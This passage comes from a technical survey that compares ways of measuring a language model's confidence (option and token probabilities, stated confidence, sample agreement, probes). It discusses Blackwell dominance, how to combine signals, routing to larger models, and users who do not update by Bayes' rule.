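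Ties among the stated values explain the figures below 0.5 more simply. Suppose a model states 90% for two answers whose option probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. The line predicts higher confidence for the first answer, so the first answer has the lower remainder even though it is more likely to be right. When many stated values are tied, the remainder ranks answers largely in reverse order of option probability. Gemma 4 stated 100 for nearly every answer on MMLU-Pro, and its remainder had an AUROC of 0.215, close to the 0.20 that reversing the option probability would give. This effect makes the remainder worse at predicting abstention, so the result for abstention is still convincing.

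Kumaran and colleagues' work on how models compute stated confidence helps explain the result. They traced stated confidence to the hidden state just after the answer, and studied when it forms by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" vector to Gemma 3's hidden states at different points. The vector changed stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25 when added at the line break after the answer, and in layers 30 to 35 when added at the colon where the model was about to write its confidence.

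A model's hidden state at one token can depend only on earlier tokens, and the line break came before the request for a rating, so Gemma 3 must have formed something like a confidence judgement before being asked for one. Kumaran found that a probe at the corresponding position in Gemma 4 predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66.

### Reasoning models

The option probability loses its advantage in models that reason before answering. Kumaran tested four such models and could read token probabilities from two, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. The question sets also included SuperGPQA, with hard graduate-level questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, with very hard open-answer questions.

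| Questions | Gemini, token score | Gemini, stated phrase | Qwen, token score | Qwen, stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 | – | – |

Stated confidence has the higher AUROC in four of the seven comparisons, but the way Kumaran read the token score may partly explain this. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer and read the option probabilities there. For Gemini on SuperGPQA, this gave an AUROC of only about 0.52, so Kumaran used the probabilities after the full reasoning instead. The request for stated confidence always included the full reasoning. As Kim and Kang found with different prompts, the ranking can depend on where one reads the token score.

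The regressions are also harder to interpret here. For Gemini on MMLU-Pro, the token score had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, so stated confidence can't dominate it if the confidence phrases are in the right order. Yet the token score added only 0.3% of R² to stated confidence, which would suggest that stated confidence does dominate. The two results may conflict because token scores after reasoning cluster near 1. AUROC uses the order of the scores, but such small differences barely affect a regression on the probabilities. Chance could also have contributed.

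In all four reasoning models, stated confidence usually predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.16 over 16 combinations. These figures may not hold for the stronger reasoning models that have appeared since.

### Multiple-choice and open answers

The format of the question also matters. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested all three signals on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 four-option questions in each of seven languages. They compared the softmax over option letters, agreement among ten samples, a stated percentage, and a hedge such as "possibly".

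For each language, native speakers gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that each of 80 hedged answers conveyed. To convert hedges into probabilities, a distribution was fitted to these ranges, and new hedges were rated by their similarity to those the speakers had judged. Speakers of different languages disagreed noticeably. For example, Japanese annotators gave lower probabilities to confident phrases than the others did.

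On multiple-choice questions, option probabilities had the best calibration and AUROC, and agreement ranked second overall. Stated percentages had the worst calibration. Instruction training generally raised the AUROC of option probabilities and agreement but made their calibration worse. This training could therefore help users who recalibrate the scores, even though it misleads those who take them at face value.

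Terranova and colleagues then removed the options and gave five models 500 questions per language. They compared hedges with the mean probability of the answer's tokens.

| | Mean token probability | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 0.277 | 0.251 |
| ECE | 0.537 | 0.490 |
| Brier score | 0.489 | 0.405 |
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.564 |

The table supports the conclusion that token probabilities lose most of their advantage when the model has to choose its own wording. It does not support the stronger conclusion of Terranova and colleagues that hedges do better on open answers, because the two prompts produced different answers and the AUROCs are nearly equal and close to chance. Taken at face value, both signals are also much worse than giving every answer a probability equal to the overall share right, which would have a Brier score of about 0.20 for the first prompt and 0.19 for the second.

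### Coding text for social science

Social scientists use language models to rate texts for qualities such as politeness. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate 14 such qualities from 0 to 100. They counted a rating as right if it was within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points. They compared stated confidence and resampling in all eight models. In the four open models, they also included two signals based on log-probabilities, the length-normalised probability of the rating's tokens and P(True).

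The length-normalised probability had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in every open model. The resampling signal was the share of ratings that fell within the range containing the most ratings. On a smaller sample of texts, this share had a higher ECE than stated confidence in seven of the eight models.

Recalibration removed most of the differences. The table gives Brier scores before and after Platt scaling for two of the models.

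| Model | Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Length-normalised probability | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| | P(True) | 0.663 | 0.170 |
| | Stated number | 0.376 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length-normalised probability | 0.261 | 0.211 |
| | P(True) | 0.599 | 0.214 |
| | Stated number | 0.420 | 0.215 |

Before recalibration, the length-normalised probability looks far better than the other two signals. After recalibration, the three are almost level for Qwen2.5-7B, and the stated number is slightly ahead for DeepSeek-R1-7B. The stated number came with its own set of ratings, so only the other two signals describe the same answers. Miscalibration accounted for nearly all of the original gap between those two.

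Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the scores distinct and in the same order, so a Bayesian loses no information. Wang and colleagues warn that it squeezes the scores into a narrow range and so destroys their ability to separate right ratings from wrong ones, but the narrow range more likely means that the signals already contained little information. Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling, although its Brier scores for these two models were 0.22 to 0.25, worse than Platt scaling's in every case.

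They also give an example where filtering by confidence made an estimate less accurate. GPT-5-nano rated about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee by how strongly they favoured tighter monetary policy. The researchers then estimated how this stance varied with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all the model's ratings, and 0.026 with only the ratings given more than 90% confidence. A slope depends on which errors remain as well as how many, so a signal that ranks higher for telling right answers from wrong ones may not be more useful for estimating a slope.

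### Marking errors in translations

In machine translation, the better signal depended on the model. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used existing translations from English into five languages by two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. People had already marked the errors, so all the signals could be compared on the same text with the same human labels. The unit of comparison was a single token, not a whole answer.

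The study compared the token's probability and the entropy of the model's next-token distribution with five kinds of stated confidence. For some of the five, the model gave a number or a label for each word, and for one it listed doubtful passages. Entropy had the highest AUROC for Aya23, while stated numbers had the highest for Llama3-70B.

The researchers also used separate sentences to choose a cut-off for each signal, then calculated F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged tokens that were errors. For Llama3-70B, labels for each word had an average F1 of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for entropy. For Aya23, the labels scored 0.10 and entropy scored 0.13. All four scores are low, but they are above random guessing, which scored 0.06 for Llama3-70B and 0.04 for Aya23.

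Entropy also had the lowest average ECE, at 0.06 for Aya23 and 0.05 for Llama3-70B. Errors were rare, however. Flagging tokens at random, at the rate errors occur, gives an F1 roughly equal to the error rate, so about 4% of Aya23's tokens and 6% of Llama3-70B's were wrong. Stating 95% confidence in every token would therefore give an average ECE of about 0.03, lower than entropy's, without indicating which tokens are wrong.

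The two kinds of signal were nearly unrelated, with rank correlations from −0.14 to 0.19. A dominated signal's errors can be independent of the other signal's, so the low correlations don't rule out either kind dominating the other.

### When samples repeat a misconception

If a model says "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is zero and the wrong answer looks certain. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error in *The Confidence Manifold* using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on hidden states far outperformed both semantic entropy and P(True) on these questions, but tied with them on ordinary ones. This fits what Darshan and colleagues found when a model repeated the same wrong answer.

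The size of the probes' lead is hard to interpret because Cho and colleagues trained and tested the probes on right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, not on answers the models had written. Semantic entropy has one value per question, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on a set that contains one right and one wrong answer to each question, however well it detects the model's own mistakes. P(True) can rate a supplied answer, so it is the fairer comparison for a probe.

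### A conflict between token entropy and samples

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports the opposite problem, in which token probabilities are near 1 even though the samples disagree. The study tested four models with 360 million to about 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Mean token entropy was close to zero for both right and wrong answers in 32 of 35 comparisons. Mudgal attributes this to token probabilities above 0.999 and concludes that semantic entropy works at this scale but token-level signals don't.

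In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy was 1.922 bits, the same as for the five presidents.

The two readings can't both be correct for the same prompt and settings. Mudgal lists one configuration for all experiments, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.95 and discards the rest. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, it would be the only token left, and all five samples would be "D".

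Mudgal describes the small models' multiple-choice answers as often only two to five tokens long, yet semantic routing typically used about 640 tokens per question, five times the limit of 128 tokens per response. The samples were therefore probably long responses from which the software extracted a letter, while the token entropy came from short ones. The two procedures may also have used different prompts. The paper includes neither prompts nor code, so this is only a guess.

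The evidence for semantic entropy is also indirect. Mudgal sent questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model, and accuracy rose by up to 50 percentage points. But sending randomly chosen questions to the larger model could also produce much of that gain, and Mudgal didn't test this. Each comparison used only 20 to 50 questions, and the same small model scored 70% on one question set in one comparison and 40% on that set in another. Terranova and colleagues included models as small as 1 billion parameters and found that option probabilities were the most effective signal on multiple-choice questions, so small models' token probabilities can be useful.

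### Whether these results can show dominance

| Study | Signals | Same answers for each signal? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran | Token score, stated confidence | Yes, apart from missing ratings | AUROC, regression |
| Terranova and colleagues | All three | No | ECE, AUROC, Brier score |
| Wang and colleagues | All three | Only for the two based on log-probabilities | ECE, Brier score |
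| Marashian and colleagues | Token score, stated confidence | Yes | F1, ECE, AUROC |
| Cho and colleagues | Probes, semantic entropy, P(True) | Probes use the dataset's answers | AUROC |
| Mudgal | Token entropy, semantic entropy | No | Accuracy after routing |

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are correct against confidence. If it also gave the number of answers in each bin, readers could work out the counts needed to test binned scores for Blackwell dominance. Wang and colleagues link to their data and code, which could allow this test for their two log-probability signals.

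Kumaran's figures already allow one test. The decision to commit or abstain is a form of stated confidence with only two values, and Kumaran reports how often each model abstained on right and wrong answers, which is enough to draw the decision's whole ROC curve. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 committed to 85.9% of its right answers and 83.1% of its wrong ones, so the curve has a single corner at (0.831, 0.859).

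Any concave ROC curve that passes below this corner must lie under a straight line through it that doesn't cut off (0, 0) or (1, 1). The largest area under such a line, within the square, is

1 − 0.5 × (0.141/0.169) = 0.583

where 0.141 and 0.169 are the shares of right and wrong answers on which Gemma 4 abstained. The option probability's AUROC is 0.660, so its concave curve has to pass above the corner. On these estimates, the option probability dominates the model's own decision about whether to stand by its answer. The margin of 0.077 is only about 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence is weak.

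For GPT-4o on the same questions, the option probability has an AUROC of 0.742, but it would need one above 0.779 to guarantee dominance. GPT-4o was right on 80% of the answers it stood by and on 64% of all its answers. The published figures don't show whether the option probability could pick out an equally large group of answers that was at least as accurate.

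## Choosing or combining signals when neither dominates

A user who knows their own acceptance threshold doesn't need one signal to dominate. They can work out what each signal would have earned on graded answers and use the one that earned more. At threshold t, an accepted right answer earns 1 and an accepted wrong one costs t/(1 − t). For the thousand graded answers used to test for dominance, the totals are:

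| Threshold | Cost of an error | Token score | Stated confidence | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 377 | 340 | 333 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 310 | 240 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A user with a threshold of 0.4 gets no help from the samples. Even answers with mixed samples are right 51% of the time, so the user accepts everything. The token score lets the same user reject the worst 290 answers.

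### Giving the model the threshold

A user can also tell the model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes adding an instruction to test questions. The instruction states the payoffs in the table, with 0 for "I don't know", and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with these payoffs and a different target for each question. An earlier attempt by other researchers produced a model that ignored the target. The paper attributes this to a step that rescaled the rewards within each group of answers, which usually erased the difference between a small penalty and a large one. The new method removes that step and gradually scales down the rewards at high targets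 to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

An accuracy of 81% is too low for a user whose threshold is 0.9, because 100 such answers would earn 81 − 9 × 19 = −90. If we treat the averages as describing one set of 100 questions, the low target gives 81 answers with 55 right, and the high target gives 51 answers with 41 right. The 30 answers given only at the low target were therefore right about 46% of the time. Of these two settings, the low target is better for users with thresholds below about 0.46, and the high target is better for users with thresholds between about 0.46 and 0.81. Users with higher thresholds do better to reject all the answers.

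### One signal for many users

A company that shows the same signal to all its customers can't choose a different signal for each threshold. If it knows roughly what thresholds its customers have, it can compare the signals by their average payoff over those thresholds. If it doesn't, it can use the informativeness gap that Feng and colleagues propose. The gap of signal X over signal Y is the largest amount by which the expected payoff with X exceeds the expected payoff with Y, over all decisions where each action's payoffs for a right and a wrong answer differ by at most 1. Without that limit, multiplying every payoff by some factor would multiply the gap by the same factor.

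For calibrated signals, a user with only two actions always attains the largest difference, and the gap is

gap of X over Y = 2 × max over t of [S_X(t) − S_Y(t)]

where S(t) is the area under the cumulative distribution of the posteriors up to t, as in Blackwell's area test. The gap of X over Y is zero exactly when Y dominates X.

In the thousand-answer example, the samples have their largest advantage at t = 0.833, where their area is 0.250 and the token score's is 0.233, a gap of 0.017. The token score has its largest advantage at t = 0.513, where its area is 0.059 and the samples' is 0, a gap of 0.059. A company that wants to limit any customer's largest possible loss from its choice should therefore pick the token score.

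That conclusion depends on the normalisation, which reduces the stakes for strict users. If accepting a right answer earns every user 1, as in the payoff table, the samples' largest advantage is 0.10 per answer and the token score's is 0.12. A company with mostly strict customers could reasonably choose the samples.

The general version of the gap covers miscalibrated scores and assumes that users take them at face value. It replaces S(t) with

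C(t) = Σ P(x) × (t − share right at x), over readings x with a score of at most t

The scores determine which answers a user with threshold t rejects, and the observed frequencies determine the value of those rejections. For a calibrated score, C(t) equals S(t). In the example, the recalibrated token score has a gap of 0.096 over stated confidence if users recalibrate the stated numbers too, but 0.30 if they use them as stated. The larger gap comes from users with thresholds just below 0.95, who accept all 600 answers with 95% stated confidence although only 70% of them are right. In these normalised units, a user's loss from miscalibration is at most twice the ECE.

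Feng and colleagues applied the measure to four language models that forecast rain and Bitcoin prices. Exact dominance was rare, but one model's gap over the other was at most 0.05 in over 80% of the 60 pairs. The gaps compare forecasts taken at face value, so they don't show how often one recalibrated forecast would nearly dominate another.

In one rain task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the better Brier score and Qwen-Plus had the better ECE. Gemini's gap over Qwen was 0.215 and Qwen's gap over Gemini was 0.082, so comparing the gaps favours Gemini. But a user with a threshold of 0.23 would have done better with Qwen.

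They also tested six recalibration methods. In nearly half of the cases, temperature scaling left at least one user more than 0.05 worse off than the raw forecasts did. Only users who take the new numbers at face value are worse off, because temperature scaling never maps two different scores to the same number.

### Using both signals

Liang notes that two signals together are at least as informative as either alone. But how much the second adds depends on their joint distribution, which the thousand-answer table doesn't contain.

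Two possibilities fit that table. In the first, the token score and unanimity are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. Then 100 right answers and 3 wrong ones have both a high token score and unanimous samples, so the posterior probability that such an answer is right is 0.971. In the second, every unanimous answer, right or wrong, has a high token score.

| Threshold | Better single signal | Both, if independent | Both, if unanimous answers all score high |
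|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 377 | 400 | 377 |
| 0.5 | 310 | 330 | 310 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 130 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

In the last column, the pair is worth exactly as much to each accept-or-reject user as whichever signal is better for that user. Feng and colleagues call the least informative signal that dominates two others their join, and here the pair is equivalent to it. No pair can be worth less than the better of its two signals, so a company that can show customers both signals and teach them to read the combinations doesn't have to choose.

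If the signals are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, you can combine them by multiplication. The overall odds of being right are 600 to 400, or 1.5. A high token score is 3.33 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, and unanimity is 6.67 times as common, so the odds become 1.5 × 3.33 × 6.67 = 33.3, a probability of 0.971. In the second case, the same calculation would also give 0.971, but the true posterior is 0.909, because the calculation counts the overlapping evidence twice.

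### A dominated signal can still add value

In the example, the token score dominates stated confidence, and the editor, whose threshold is 0.8, gains nothing from stated confidence alone. If the model produced its stated confidence by garbling the token score, the editor could stop collecting stated confidence without losing anything.

But the same counts could come from two signals that are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. Then 210 right answers and 27 wrong ones have both a high token score and a stated confidence of 95%, so answers in this group are right 88.6% of the time. By accepting only these, the editor earns 210 − 4 × 27 = 102, compared with 60 from the token score alone. Stated confidence therefore adds 42, even though it is dominated and worthless to the editor by itself.

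*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* defines the added value of a second signal as the best payoff with both signals minus the best payoff with the first alone. An evaluator can estimate it by training one model to predict correctness from both signals and another to predict it from the first, then taking the best action under each prediction for each answer and averaging the difference in payoff. The added value is zero for every user if the second signal is independent of correctness given the first. It can also be zero for a particular user if the second signal never moves the posterior across that user's threshold.

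*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) applies a similar standard to a model's check of its own answers, which is worth using only if it adds to what the output probabilities provide. In Kumaran's regressions, the median unique share of the stated signals was about 2%, which suggests that stated confidence often adds little.

Two signals that are uninformative on their own can together reveal whether a model's answer is correct. Suppose a model guesses at random on questions with two options, A and B, and each option is correct half the time. Someone who sees only the model's choice or only the answer key can't tell better than chance whether the model was right, but someone who sees both can check whether they match.

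This makes the Blackwell order a poor guide to choosing a second signal. A user who already has the answer key should choose the model's letter over any imperfect token score, even though the token score dominates the letter when each is used alone. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) shows that one signal is at least as valuable as another, whatever other signals the user has, exactly when every reading of the better signal either reveals the state or determines the other signal's reading.

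A stated 83% passes this test against its rounded version, because 83% always rounds to 80%. The full distribution from which a model draws its stated number dominates that number, but fails the test whenever the draw is random. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) makes the related point that a seller's signal that completes a buyer's information needn't dominate other signals that would also complete it.

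### Overfitting and the cost of samples

Learning the joint distribution takes more graded answers than learning each signal separately. Three levels of token score, three of stated confidence and two of unanimity make eighteen combinations, some of them rare. In the independent case above, the user with a threshold of 0.9 earns 7 of the 80 from a group of 70 right answers and 7 wrong ones. One more wrong answer would turn that gain into a loss of 2. Using separate answers for fitting and testing therefore matters even more for a combination than for a single signal.

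A logistic regression with one weight per signal needs less data than a full table, but it can't represent the answer-key example, where neither letter has any effect alone. A fixed average needs no fitting, but it is a garbling of the pair, so it can be less useful than either signal alone.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared signals on 50 very hard science questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, stated confidence had the lowest error rate on accepted answers when averaged across rejection rates, and an average of the signals' ranks had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). With only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

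Samples also cost money. The editor gains 60 more per thousand answers from the ten samples than from the token score, in units of the effort saved by a right answer, so sampling is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.06 per answer. An editor with both signals can take fewer samples. If the two are independent as before, even a unanimous answer is right only 75% of the time when its token score is low. The editor would therefore reject the 290 answers with low scores whatever the samples showed, and needn't sample for them. For the rest, the editor can stop at the first sample that disagrees.

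### Routing questions to a larger model

Routing applies these choices automatically. A small model answers each question, and a program decides which questions to send to a larger, more expensive model. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested routing on 250 maths word problems, using the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. We can calculate from their accuracy figures that both models were right on 28.4% of the problems, only the large one on 20%, only the small one on 8.8%, and neither on 42.8%.

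Escalating improves the answer only in the 20% of cases where the large model is right and the small model is wrong. A router therefore faces more than two relevant states, and the signal that better predicts the small model's mistakes may not be the better one for routing. The table gives the AUROC for both purposes.

| Signal | Small model is wrong | Escalating would help |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.871 | 0.734 |
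| Token score | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| Equal-weight combination | 0.852 | 0.749 |

The combination is slightly worse than entropy in the first column and slightly better in the second. In another experiment, resampling the same questions moved entropy's AUROC by 0.037, so neither difference means much.

On artificial arithmetic problems, adding the token score lowered the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 0.830 to 0.752. The token score's own AUROC was 0.431, which is below chance. Extra information can't make a Bayesian's decisions worse, so the drop comes from weighting the signals equally. In an earlier pilot with 15 such problems, the combination had an AUROC of 1.

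Pishehvar and colleagues also compared entropy with how hard each arithmetic problem looks, measured by multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations. This measure, which requires no sampling, had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830 in two runs, compared with 0.830 and 0.867 for entropy. Even equal AUROCs wouldn't establish their conclusion that the ten samples added nothing, because two equally good signals can still complement each other, and the rank correlation between entropy and difficulty was only 0.66. Testing the two signals together would settle whether the samples help.

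On the word problems, escalating the 56% with the highest entropy gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random escalation at the same rate and 48.4% for using the large model every time. But the router pays for its samples on every question. If a call to the large model costs γ times as much as a call to the small one, k samples and an escalation rate of r cost

k + rγ

With k = 10 and γ = 12, this comes to 16.7, more than the 12 needed to use the large model every time. Five samples detected mistakes as well as ten did and lowered the total to 11.6, at an accuracy of 52%. With three samples, the AUROC dropped from about 0.86 to 0.79. The saving is small, and it is uncertain because γ is estimated from the models' sizes. The lead in accuracy over the large model is also uncertain, because it is nine questions out of 250 and the cut-off was picked on the same questions.

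Agreement also worked better than stated confidence for routing in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026). A router that escalated the 45% of questions with the least agreement among five samples got 55.2% of 500 questions right, compared with 52.4% for random escalation, while stated confidence was unusable. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) cites a benchmark with more than 1,500 configurations in which probes and a token score did better than stated confidence, though only for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

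The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) also describes stated confidence as poorly aligned with correctness, but reports that a model's check of its own answer can work when combined with other mechanisms. A signal that is weak alone can still help if it adds information the others lack.

A router doesn't need a calibrated signal. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) presents a method that divides agreement into levels and learns when to pass a question to an expert. The method works even if accuracy doesn't rise with agreement.

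### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching, running code and editing files. Knowing how reliable each step is isn't enough to decide whether to trust the result. Suppose a task has two steps, each right 90% of the time, and succeeds only if both are right. It succeeds 80% of the time if the two errors never occur in the same run, 81% if they are independent, and 90% if they always occur together. A user who requires at least an 85% chance of success should accept the result only in the last case, although a stated confidence of 90% at each step would be calibrated in all three.

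In their survey of agents, Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. The step number is available without extra computation, so the relevant measure is how much information stated confidence adds beyond it.

Lin and colleagues also found that pooling the runs hid overconfidence that appeared only in later steps. Early and late steps therefore need separate recalibration, since a stated 90% might be reliable enough to meet a user's threshold at step 5 but not at step 45.

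## When the user of the signal is not Bayesian

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the user of the signal reasons by Bayes' rule, but the model doesn't have to. Even if a model chooses its stated confidence by imitating the tone of confident writers, a Bayesian who has seen the model's record can use the signal, so the signal can be ranked like any other.

The guarantee fails when whoever acts on the signal misreads it. In the earlier case, half the answers are right, every right answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one scores 0.95, so no signal could be more informative. But suppose a program accepts any answer that scores above 0.6, gaining 20 from a right answer and losing 30 on a wrong one. It accepts everything and loses 5 per answer on average. With an uninformative signal that is always 0.5, the same program would reject everything and lose nothing.

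### Overreaction and underreaction

People can misread calibrated scores too. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies users who distort Bayesian posteriors in a fixed way. When Bayes' rule gives a probability p, such a user believes φ(p) instead, regardless of which signal produced p, and chooses the action that would be best if the probability were φ(p). The action's true expected payoff still depends on p.

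His examples use the same stakes as the program above, so accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it has at least a 0.6 chance of being right. Half the answers are right, so a user with no signal rejects every answer and gets 0.

Suppose a signal has two readings, with posteriors of 0 and 9/16. Both are below 0.6, so a Bayesian still rejects everything. A user who overreacts might read 9/16 as 5/8 and accept, for an expected payoff of

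20 × 9/16 − 30 × 7/16 = −1.875

The higher reading occurs for eight ninths of the answers, so the average loss over all answers is 1.67. This user would be better off without the signal. Whitmeyer notes that anyone who overreacts to information can lose arbitrarily much from having it, depending on the decision they face.

The harm from underreaction is subtler. Suppose a user's beliefs move only halfway from the prior of 1/2 to the Bayesian posterior. The table compares a three-reading signal with a garbling that merges its top two readings.

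| Signal | Posterior | Share of answers | User's belief | Payoff from accepting | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three readings | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | −30 | reject |
| | 5/8 | 1/3 | 9/16 | 1.25 | reject |
| | 7/8 | 1/3 | 11/16 | 13.75 | accept |
| Two readings | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | −30 | reject |
| | 3/4 | 2/3 | 5/8 | 7.5 | accept |

A Bayesian earns 5 per answer with either signal. The underreacting user earns 5 with the two-reading signal but only 13.75/3 = 4.58 with the three-reading signal, because the extra detail leads them to reject the answers at 5/8.

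Still, 4.58 is much better than nothing. Whitmeyer credits Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023) with showing that information never leaves an underreacting user worse off than having none. For a user who would otherwise reject everything, this is because their belief passes the threshold only when the true posterior does too. Every answer they accept is therefore worth accepting, and their only mistake is to reject some good ones.

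### Whitmeyer's theorem

Both failures have the same mathematical cause. Let W(p) be the user's true expected payoff when the Bayesian posterior is p. A more informative signal spreads the posteriors out without changing their average, which never lowers the average of W if W is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

For a Bayesian with these stakes, W is 0 up to p = 0.6 and then rises steadily, so it is convex. The underreacting user accepts only once p reaches 0.7, where W jumps from 0 to 5. A user who doubles every move away from 1/2, as in the overreaction example, accepts from p = 0.55, where W drops from 0 to −2.5. A convex function can't jump at a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so W is not convex for either of these two users, and each can do worse with a more informative signal.

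Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort posteriors in a fixed way, only Bayes' rule guarantees that a more informative signal is at least as good in every decision and strictly better in some. The guarantee therefore fails under several well-known models of human judgement, including conservatism (Edwards, 1968), confirmation bias (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) and Grether's 1980 model, in which people give the wrong weight to the prior or the evidence.

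The theorem guarantees only that a non-Bayesian rule fails one of the two requirements somewhere, so a better signal won't necessarily make a non-Bayesian user do worse. For example, an editor who misjudges posteriors slightly, but never enough to move one across the editor's threshold, makes the same choices as a Bayesian.

The requirement that better information sometimes be strictly better also matters here, because correctness has only two states, and with two states better information never harms one kind of non-Bayesian. Whitmeyer calls this pattern extreme-belief aversion. For example, someone might read every posterior from 10% to 90% correctly but treat anything above 90% as 90% and anything below 10% as 10%. With a threshold of 0.6 for accepting an answer, this person acts exactly like a Bayesian. With a threshold of 0.95, they reject every answer, so a signal that picks out a group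 of answers that are 99% right neither helps nor harms them.

This exception disappears with three or more states, as in the earlier example where the user needed to know whether a wrong date had its day and month swapped or was beyond repair. For such a user, the only fixed distortion that avoids harm is to hold the same belief whatever the signal, except possibly at beliefs that rule out a state.

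The theorem doesn't cover the program that takes scores at face value, because the program's distortion isn't fixed. It would treat answers that are right 70% of the time as 95% likely to be right if they came from one model and 70% likely if they came from another. When the distortion can depend on the signal, other rules besides Bayes' rule also pass. Whitmeyer constructs a user whose beliefs stay within limits that widen as signals become more informative. For the two signals in the table, the limits are 0.25 to 0.75 with two readings and 0.23 to 0.77 with three, and the user earns 5 with both.

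He then shows that two reasonable conditions restore the original result. A user who learns nothing must keep the prior, and readings from different signals must lead to the same belief if they occur at the same rate on right answers and at the same rate on wrong answers.

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, ask whether non-Bayesians could have a different order over signals. Blackwell's order has two equivalent descriptions, one in terms of payoffs and one in terms of adding information. Yang and Yang look for updating rules that allow an order that also has two equivalent descriptions and compares every pair of signals that Blackwell's garbling test compares. Among rules that distort posteriors in a fixed way for each prior, only those equivalent to Bayes' rule after a continuous, reversible change of scale for beliefs allow such an order.

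For example, suppose a user squares the likelihood ratio of every piece of evidence, so a reading three times as common among right answers multiplies the odds by nine instead of three. The square root of this user's odds then follows Bayes' rule. The user is consistent enough to have an order, but it can't be Blackwell's, because a user who squares the evidence overreacts to it.

### What users earn and what they expect

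Whitmeyer's main theorem concerns what users actually earn. The conclusion changes if we use what they believe they will earn instead. The underreacting user believes that an answer with a posterior of 7/8 has an 11/16 chance of being right, so accepting it seems to be worth 4.375.

| Signal | Payoff the user expects | Payoff the user earns |
|---|---|---|
| Three readings | 1.46 | 4.58 |
| Two readings | 0.83 | 5 |

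This user would choose the three-reading signal and do worse with it. A company that asked customers which confidence display they found more useful could be misled in the same way.

Whitmeyer proves that, by this standard, the fixed distortions that meet both requirements are the affine ones. For two states, these have the form φ(p) = ap + b, where a is not zero. Moving halfway to the prior is affine, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. So is φ(p) = 1 − p, which describes someone who reads every signal backwards. That person always expects to benefit from better information, even though they accept the wrong answers and reject the right ones.

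### Users who choose with noise

A user can also update perfectly and then choose carelessly. Logit choice can describe such a user, with the formula applied to the decision to accept or reject instead of to a model's choice of tokens. If accepting has an expected gain of d, rejecting has a payoff of zero and the noise parameter is 1, the user accepts with probability e^d/(1 + e^d). The expected payoff is therefore

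d × e^d/(1 + e^d)

Suppose accepting a right answer gains 10, accepting a wrong one loses 10, and 65% of answers are right. With no signal, the expected gain from accepting is d = 3 for every answer, and the user gets 2.858 on average. Now suppose a signal divides the answers into two equal groups, one right 55% of the time and the other 75%. Then d is 1 in the first group and 5 in the second, so the user gets (0.731 + 4.967)/2 = 2.849 on average, slightly less than without the signal.

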